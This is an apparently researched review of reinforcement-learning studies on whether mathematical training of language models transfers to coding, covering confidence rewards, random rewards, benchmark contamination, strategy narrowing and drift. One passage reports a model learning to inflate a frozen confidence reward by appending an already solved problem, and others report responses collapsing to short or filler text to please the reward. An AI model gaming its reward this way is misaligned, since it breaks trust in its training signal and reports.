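| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the best-known result, training Qwen2.5-3B with reference answers added 9.2 points on MATH-500 and nothing on code, while training it with Intuitor, which uses only the model's confidence, added 6.8 points on MATH-500 and 6.0 on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor transfers better because it rewards the whole path to an answer and not just the result. The Intuitor-trained model wrote longer responses and often reasoned in prose before giving its code.

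That advantage on code nearly disappeared in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Even at 3 billion, it depended on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench without the penalty and 9.0% with a very small one. The 15.3% score came from the best of the four settings tried. MATH-500 scores hardly changed across these settings, so testing only mathematics would not have revealed the weaker code scores.

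Two further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model help separate the possible causes. In one, Zhao and colleagues rewarded attempts that agreed with the most common answer in their group, whether or not it was right. The model scored 63.6% on MATH-500, the same as with reference answers, so the gain in mathematics did not require an answer key. In the other, they used self-certainty on programming problems from Codeforces instead of MATH. The model again scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, so the gain in code did not depend on training on mathematics.

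### Learning to produce usable output

The clearest example of another effect of such training is the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, it often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it solved 0.2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems and none of LiveCodeBench. After training with Intuitor, it solved 71.1% of GSM8K and 9.9% of LiveCodeBench. One pass through the MATH training set takes only about 59 updates, and the reward didn't depend on whether answers were correct, so the model probably didn't learn arithmetic in that time. It more likely learned to answer in a way that let it use what it already knew.

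Qwen2.5-7B probably had a similar problem. It started at 2.6% on code, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 9.3%, and Zhao and colleagues mention that before training it would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with either reward raised its score to about 20%. The Llama and OLMo models, which had already been trained to respond to requests, gained at most 2.8 points on code. Qwen3-14B started at 35.8% and gained nothing.

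Some evidence suggests that learning the output format does not explain the whole gain. Qwen2.5-14B could already solve 22% of the programming problems and still gained 8 points. Scores on LiveCodeBench also kept rising after MATH-500 had levelled off, whereas format repair alone should show its full effect early. Zhao and colleagues examined answers to ten LiveCodeBench questions during the training run on Codeforces problems. The model first stopped producing invalid code and later began to reason before coding. Both changes may therefore contribute to the gain, but ten questions are too few to show how much each one matters.

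If a model gets better at code because it learned to produce usable output, the gain is weak evidence that mathematical reasoning transfers to code. A few worked examples in the prompt, or ordinary instruction tuning, might have produced the same gain.

### Confidence rewards on programming problems

If confidence could replace reference answers, it would be especially valuable for programming, where good tests take a lot of work to write. Jin, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, tried this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained models on 6,753 programming problems, so their results are about using confidence in place of tests, not about transfer from mathematics to code.

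They compared self-certainty with three other rewards. One favours low entropy in the model's next-token probabilities, another favours responses whose tokens the model gave high probability, and the third favours a large gap between the two most probable tokens. The baseline was GRPO with real tests.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, all four rewards helped at first and then stopped helping. GRPO with tests reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps. The entropy reward was briefly ahead, at 16.6% after 30 steps. Self-certainty peaked at about 15% near step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200.

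In the main comparison, when the reward was the model's own confidence, average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while the model trained with tests still wrote about 5,300. Short responses received higher confidence scores however hard the problem was. In some other runs, the model instead filled the whole limit of 8,192 tokens with text it was almost certain of. Confidence also rose for both right and wrong programs, so the reward became worse at telling them apart as training went on. A penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

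Zhao and colleagues had reported stable training with Intuitor, as long as the model being trained also supplied the confidence scores. When a frozen copy supplied them, the model learned after about 100 updates to raise its reward by adding an already solved problem to its answer. The longer runs by Jin and colleagues suggest that using scores from the current model is not enough to prevent collapse, at least on code.

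A short period of confidence training could still reduce how much testing is needed. GRPO reached 15.1% when started from the self-certainty model at step 50, about the same as when started from scratch. When started from step 105, it reached only 12.0%, even after 40 more steps with real tests.

The results for other models are mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 22.1% with tests and at most 17.1% with a confidence reward. Qwen3-4B was the exception, scoring higher with self-certainty (41.5%) than with tests (34.6%), and its responses did not shorten as much. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is larger and still collapsed. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, self-certainty's advantage for Qwen3-4B disappeared, with scores of 26.3% and 26.5%.

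Jin and colleagues included a control that rewarded programs at random. In a longer-context run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, more than any of the four confidence rewards but less than the 18.5% from test-based rewards. Random rewards may have done better than confidence rewards because they changed the model less. Even so, confidence rewards that do no better than random ones are not teaching the model much about programming.

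### Rewarding answers at random

In earlier work on mathematics, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards, including a random one. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
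| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers.

The effect did not extend to most other model families. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse under random and wrong rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models benefited from wrong answers but less reliably from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use little or no labelled data. These methods also produced strong gains on Qwen and often none on other models.

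They trace much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and made up its output, 10.816653826391969. This is correct to fourteen decimal places, and the model went on to give the exact answer, 3√13.

Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for solutions without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, the model used code in over 95% of its solutions. Problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of the gain, averaged over the different rewards.

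Shao and colleagues then induced code reasoning without any training, by making every solution begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had written no code before, rose from 3.0% to 13.0%. The sentence lowered the scores of all five other models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, including Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. The gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers survived a similar restriction, so code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Less repetition may also contribute.

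This connection between mathematics and code differs from transfer because the model solved mathematical problems in a programming style it already had. Shao and colleagues did not test whether its programs improved.

### Why a coin toss might have an effect

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far. Without clipping, random rewards should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, leaving no change on average. With limits of 20% either way, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can stop the token's probability from falling further but never from rising. The model therefore drifts slowly towards outputs it was already likely to produce. When Shao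 and colleagues removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which by itself does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains may be less specific to Qwen2.5-Math than they first appeared.

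Chen and colleagues cite other experiments, by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 replicates, but the starting model, the prompt and probably the random seed affect whether it appears elsewhere.

### A starting score that was too low

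Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, with official or standardised scores. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured how large this effect can be. With the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500, close to the starting score that Shao and colleagues used. Without the template, it scored 72.2%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with the template and 67.6% without it.

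Random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, which is slightly less than the untrained model scored without the template. Most of this gain was therefore available without training. Training with correct answers raised the score to 78.5%, about 29 points above the original score but only about 6 above the untrained model's score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even a prompt unrelated to the task raised this model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

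### Detecting problems the model has seen

Wu and colleagues think memory accounts for much of the remaining effect. To test this, they gave models only the first part of each problem and let them continue. A model that had never seen the problem might guess its general subject but could rarely reproduce the exact wording. For example, Qwen2.5-7B received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and correctly continued with a question about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. It then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question.

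The table shows results on MATH-500 when the models saw the first 60% of each problem, with greedy decoding and no chat template.

| Model | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Right answer from partial problem | Right answer from full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 31.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 42.6% | 70.8% |
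| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 21.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 24.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, and 42% of a set of 83 AMC problems. But it reproduced none of the problems in AIME 2025 or the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both released after the model. This contrast is strong evidence that its training data included MATH-500 and the older contest problems.

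The correct answers are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor comparison because it could hardly answer even the complete problems in this setting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones, so a model can sometimes guess the answer or fill in the missing text closely enough. Memory is still the best explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6%, but some of those answers may not come from it.

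A model can have a low completion rate even if it saw the test problems in training. Qwen3-14B reproduced only 7.4% of the problems, although its developers built it from the base model that reproduced 43.6%. Further training probably made it less likely to continue a user's text, without erasing what it had learned in pre-training. It still answered a quarter of the partial problems.

### Fresh and altered problems

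A second way to look for contamination is to repeat an experiment on problems that cannot have leaked. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the reward for correctness gave partial credit for coming close:

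$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 199.5 instead of 200 earns about 0.75.

Training with this reward steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 by helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

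The experiment supports that conclusion but does not settle it. Besides being new, random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in having no method to discover, and a change of style that helps with a geometry problem may do nothing for a long calculation. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, since it resembles AIME 2024 in everything but its date. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while correct answers had a clear advantage. Each contest has only 30 problems, but the drop from a gain of about 10 points on AIME 2024 is what one would expect if memory played a part.

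Shao and colleagues, however, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling the old answers. When they rewrote the same problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. This suggests that it had memorised a method for questions with familiar wording, perhaps from many worked solutions in Python. Recalled answers and recalled methods could both contribute, and a completion test does not distinguish between them.

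*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers in the model that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning would produce the same pattern, so this definition partly assumes what the study sets out to show.

### How leaked problems distort the measurement of transfer

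Researchers have used several of the contaminated models to study transfer to code. Huan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues all trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which reproduced 43.6% of the partial MATH-500 problems. They measured its progress in math partly on MATH-500 and in code on LiveCodeBench, which is designed to use newer problems.

This combination can make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose training helps a model solve 60 more of the 500 problems, 45 because it recalls solutions more readily and 15 because it reasons better. Its score rises by 12 points, only 3 of which come from better reasoning. If the better reasoning also adds 3 points on fresh programming problems, a reader comparing 3 with 12 would conclude that most of the gain failed to transfer. But the other 9 points came from recalling competition problems, which could not have helped with new code.

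Leakage can also make a real improvement in reasoning harder to detect. If the model already recalls many solutions before training, its starting score is high and has less room to rise. If the programming benchmark has leaked too, as is likely for HumanEval and MBPP, an intervention that makes recall easier could raise both scores, and the increase could be mistaken for transfer.

The steering results are less exposed to this problem in that they are not limited to Qwen models. DynaSteer raised the MATH-500 scores of Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen3 models, and the Llama-3.1 model that Wu and colleagues tested showed little sign of having memorised the problems. For a fair comparison of gains in mathematics and code, though, both sets of test problems should be newer than the model. AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5 but not newer than models trained since. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious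 Rewards* also recommends testing several model families and using a run with random rewards as a control. In a study of transfer, that control should be scored on code as well as mathematics.

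## Why mathematical training helps some code tasks and harms others

Training a model on mathematics can raise its score on one programming benchmark and lower it on another. Training on the same problems can also raise one model's score on a benchmark while lowering another model's. Some of these changes come from models learning to produce usable output, but researchers have proposed three other explanations.

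One possible explanation is that training changes which strategies a model chooses. This would improve results on tasks that suit the favoured strategies and worsen them on tasks that need others, even if the model carries out each strategy as well as before. The second is drift, in which a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point. Gentle training would then do little harm and heavy training a lot, whatever the task. The third is that mathematics and code already supported or competed with each other in pre-training. The largest gains would then be on programming tasks that resemble mathematics.

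### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues describe a solution as two choices. Given a problem x, the model picks a strategy z from a fixed list, then uses it to write an answer y:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Reinforcement learning on a problem makes the strategies that solve it more probable. The effect carries over to a new problem x′ according to how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal features. Writing c(x′, x<sub>i</sub>) for the overlap with training problem i, the support for a strategy is the sum of the overlaps with all the training problems it solves:

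$$\text{support}(z)=\sum_{i\,:\,z\text{ solves }x_i} c(x',x_i).$$

Let S be the set of strategies with the highest support, M the set that can solve the new problem, and π₀ the probabilities before training. The main theorem is that, after enough training, the model uses only the strategies in S and keeps their original proportions. Its chance of picking a strategy that works is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x')}{\pi_0(S\mid x')}.$$

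Suppose a model is given a programming problem and picks binary search with probability 0.2, comparing every pair with probability 0.5, and dynamic programming with probability 0.3. Two training problems overlap with this one, by 0.6 and 0.4. Binary search and dynamic programming solve both, so each has a support of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Comparing every pair solves only the first, so its support is 0.6. Training keeps the two methods with the highest support. Their original probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives new probabilities of 0.4 for binary search and 0.6 for dynamic programming.

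If only binary search solves the new problem, the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If only pairwise comparison works, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0. If both work, the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.4, even though the model uses binary search twice as often.

Shorter training has a milder effect. Training multiplies each strategy's probability on the new problem by its growth factor on a training problem raised to the power of the overlap. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With an overlap of 0.5, a strategy that became four times as likely on the training problem has its probability on the new problem doubled before rescaling.

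The theory treats supervised fine-tuning differently, because a model that imitates a teacher learns only the strategies the teacher used. If the teacher solved both training problems by dynamic programming, binary search would disappear too, even though it would have worked. Fine-tuning should therefore do more damage, especially when the teacher's strategies differ from the student's. The results of Cheng and colleagues fit this. After training on a Qwen teacher's solutions, the Gemma student scored lower on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while the Qwen student scored lower on ten. But when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same teacher's solutions for much longer, its code score dipped and then rose well above the starting point. The rise may have occurred because the teacher's strategies suit programming, but the theory doesn't obviously explain the dip.

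### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that mathematics and code share one fixed list of strategies and that training leaves the model's internal features unchanged. It also assumes that no training problem's features are a linear combination of the others'. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 problems, so this last assumption requires a feature space of at least 48,000 dimensions, but the activations of a model such as Qwen2.5-7B have only 3,584.

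The theory needs a stronger assumption to predict whether the model solves a new problem than to predict which strategy it chooses. It must assume that training does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on that problem. This rules out much of what people mean by better reasoning, such as making fewer mistakes in a long calculation. The theory can show that a code score could rise without such improvements, but not that none took place.

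The rule that only the best-supported strategies survive is also strict, and it describes a limit that real training stops well short of. Under this rule, two strategies survive together only if their support is exactly equal, which will rarely happen unless they solve the same training problems.

The largest gap between the theory and the experiments is that Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlaps in Qwen or Gemma. Without those measurements, the theory can explain a gain or a loss afterwards but could not have predicted either. They fairly describe their benchmark results as compatible with the theory.

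### Evidence from solution traces

Cheng and colleagues checked whether a real model changes its strategies. They compared Qwen3-14B-Base with the version they trained on mathematics with GRPO, using 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-5.6-Luna described the strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions with no information about which model wrote each response or whether its answer was right. Another model checked the labels.

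The average number of distinct strategies per question fell by 0.58 after training, from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). The largest falls were in programming. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to find the smallest difference between two array elements at least x places apart. The base model used binary search in eight responses, compared pairs with nested loops in six and sorted the positions by value in two. The trained model used binary search in all 16.

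The trained model also used strategies that the base model's samples lacked. It did so in 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7%). One problem was to find where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared the positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

This does not mean that training created new strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance (0.95<sup>16</sup>) of being missing from 16 responses. A second batch of 16 base responses would therefore also contain some strategies missing from the first. Cheng and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7% comes from training.

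The traces are good evidence that GRPO narrowed this model's choice of strategies, but weaker evidence that the narrowing changed its scores, because the count includes strategies that failed. A much stronger test would calculate how much of the LiveCodeBench gain came from problems where the model's strategy changed, as Shao and colleagues did for the switch from prose to Python.

### Higher accuracy but fewer problems solved

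A change of strategy can also explain why a model may become more accurate on a single attempt yet solve fewer problems when it has many attempts. Training Qwen on mathematics with GRPO raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 87.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 97.8% to 96.6%, a difference of six problems.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is 15.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises to 40%, while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

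Cheng and colleagues found a case of this in programming. A CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Checking each pair takes about 5 billion steps, so a fast program has to avoid doing that, for example by sorting the list first. The base model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After GRPO training on mathematics and code together, it never solved the problem because every program it wrote ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74.

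Across the benchmark, that trained model could no longer solve 22 problems and could solve 12 new ones, but its accuracy with one attempt still rose by about 12 percentage points. Most of the increase must have come from problems that both versions could solve.

Changes on small mathematics contests are much less reliable. After training on mathematics, the number of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen solved at least once fell from 27 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once. On AIME 2025 the number rose from 23 to 25, but the trained model solved one of the two new problems only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for each change.

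Some of the lost successes in mathematics may also have been right answers reached by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that such answers inflate base models' scores over many attempts. A complete program is much harder to guess than a mathematical answer, so the losses on CodeContests are more likely to reflect a loss of real ability.

### Measuring drift

Huan and colleagues favour drift as an explanation for the damage fine-tuning does. To measure drift in the activations, they gave Qwen3-14B-Base and its trained versions the same questions and recorded the activations in every layer. They then reduced these to the two directions of greatest variation and calculated how far training had moved the average position.

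| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning, including code | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions with long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions without long traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

GRPO moved the activations least on every group of tasks, as the drift explanation requires, but the size of the shift does not predict the scores well. On non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions, GRPO and fine-tuning on long traces moved the model almost equally far, yet GRPO averaged 53.2% and fine-tuning on long traces averaged 21.1%, compared with 45.7% for the base model. Fine-tuning without long traces moved the model three times as far but averaged 29.0%. It also scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench than fine-tuning on long traces, 23.5% compared with 21.9%, despite more drift on the group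 of tasks that includes code.

Huan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If a base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a shift to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.08, and a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. The values on MATH-500 were close to these, at 0.084 after GRPO and 0.372 after fine-tuning without long traces. On an instruction-following test, they were 0.019 and 0.283, respectively.

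In a third comparison, they took text written by each trained model and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for GRPO and 10.6 for fine-tuning without long traces. In a request for a resignation email, the rank changed for 14 tokens after GRPO and for 158 after fine-tuning on long traces, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The counts exaggerate the difference because longer responses have more tokens that can change, but the words suggest that the model carried a habit from mathematics into a task where it didn't help.

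Fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high as GRPO's, so some of the extra drift may come from larger updates and not from imitation itself. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in fine-tuning, but the models then scored lower on the task they were learning, even with more epochs.

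Chen and colleagues also found that learning from a model's own solutions protects its other abilities better when the model writes new solutions during training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written before training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Having the model write new solutions at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. None of their tasks involved programming.

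### What a link between drift and forgetting can establish

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the strongest case for drift. They trained dozens of models by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, measured each model's KL divergence from the base model on the new task, and compared it with the drop in performance on older tasks. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, a curve based on divergence alone fitted the drop with an R² of 0.71. HumanEval was one of the six older benchmarks, but the result combines all six, so it is weak evidence about code in particular.

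A high learning rate, for example, could produce a correlation like this by increasing both drift and forgetting, even if drift didn't cause forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Many labellings were equally correct, because any even digit counted as a right answer for an image of a 4. They worked out which perfectly accurate labelling stayed closest to the original model and fine-tuned on that. The classifier forgot less about clothing than one trained by reinforcement learning. Because the experiment changed drift deliberately, it is much better evidence than the correlation that drift causes forgetting, though only in a tiny model.

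Later results with language models are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link between divergence and forgetting on one set of training data and often a negative link on another. It has only six results for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a clear link for a method that trains by trying random changes to the weights, but none for GRPO.

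Even a perfect measure of drift could not show whether a code score will rise or fall. In the strategy example, training moved the probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is log 2, or about 0.69, whichever strategy the new problem needs. But the success rate doubles if the problem needs binary search and falls to zero if it needs pairwise comparison.

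Drift does limit how much a score can change. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) bounds the change in either direction, and the inequality behind it gives a limit of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

for a score between 0 and 1, with the divergence measured over whole responses to the task in question. For the strategy example the limit is 0.59, and the largest change was 0.5. The limit means little for long responses, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.019 per token, a response of 100 tokens has a total of 1.9 and a limit of 0.97, which allows almost any change.

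The two explanations are also connected, because renormalising the original probabilities is the smallest possible change, by this measure, for a model that has to give up the other strategies. They differ on what happens to the strategies that remain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between a model that stops producing an old behaviour and one that still produces it in a distorted form. For the CodeContests problem about pairs, researchers could test this by starting the trained model's response with the sorting method. A correct program would mean the model had only stopped choosing the method, while a failure would mean training had damaged its ability to use it.

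### Removing code or mathematics from pre-training

Both explanations take the base model as given. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token corpus with either code or mathematics removed. They kept the total amount of training the same by using more of the remaining data. Their results therefore compare code or mathematics with the text that replaced it, and do not show the effect of adding more data.

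The researchers defined code narrowly, as programs without comments or explanations. When they removed code from the corpus, they kept text that mixes code with prose, such as a worked calculation in a notebook. Earlier studies that found code improved reasoning often counted such text as code, which could explain their different conclusion.

In the main model, including mathematics raised the score on Codeforces contest problems by 37% and on LiveCodeBench by 11% (both apparently relative improvements). It lowered the score on CRUXEval's program-tracing tasks by 17% and on MBPP by 6%. This fits the prediction that mathematics helps most with programming tasks that resemble it.

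Zhao and colleagues state that smaller models show the same pattern, but their table mostly contradicts this for the effect of mathematics on code. The scores below are percentages. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many small networks.

| Model | MATH-500: all data | MATH-500: no code | LiveCodeBench: all data | LiveCodeBench: no mathematics | CRUXEval: all data | CRUXEval: no mathematics |
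|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 35.9 | 34.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 24.8 | 21.1 |

Including mathematics helped all four models on CRUXEval, which is the opposite of the main result. It helped only one on LiveCodeBench, where the differences are all below one percentage point and could be due to chance. The table also gives the two mixture models the same average programming score even though their individual scores differ, which suggests a copying error. The claim that mathematics helps contest programming and harms program tracing is therefore based mainly on one model.

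The effect of code on mathematics is more consistent. Removing code raised the MATH-500 score of every model in the table, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. In the main model, including code lowered the MATH score by 23% in relative terms but made almost no difference on GSM8K's easier problems. So with a fixed amount of training, other text improves performance on hard mathematics more than code does.

Another experiment suggests that mathematics and code share a similar layout. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to select mathematical text laid out like code, such as solutions with numbered steps and separate cases. When this text replaced part of the other mathematics, the MATH score rose by 23%. The selected text was also much longer than typical MATH solutions, so length or detail may explain some of the gain. Code scores fell by about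 1%, even though the text was laid out like code.

### How far code is from mathematics

These experiments concern how a model first acquires its abilities. A typical transfer study instead applies a few hundred updates to a model that can already do mathematics and write code. The model may even solve mathematical problems by writing Python, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Code is therefore out-of-domain only relative to the updates.

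Some programming tasks are also largely mathematics. In the CodeContests problem about pairs, suppose the n numbers in order of size are a₁ to a<sub>n</sub>. The number in position i is larger than i − 1 others and smaller than n − i, so the sum of all the differences is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_i.$$

For 1, 4 and 6, the formula for the sum of the differences between every pair gives −2 + 0 + 12 = 10, which matches adding the differences directly (3 + 5 + 2). Finding the formula is the kind of work a MATH problem requires, and the program that uses it takes only a few lines. Tasks such as fixing a bug in a large program depend much more on reading existing code and knowing how its parts fit together.

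The subject matter of a programming task is not enough to predict how mathematical training will affect performance on it. If shared mathematics were the main reason for transfer, contest problems should benefit most. Qwen's results after GRPO fit this prediction, but Gemma's do not, since Gemma got worse on CodeContests and improved on DELTA's simulations of bouncing objects. The starting model's existing tendencies probably also matter.
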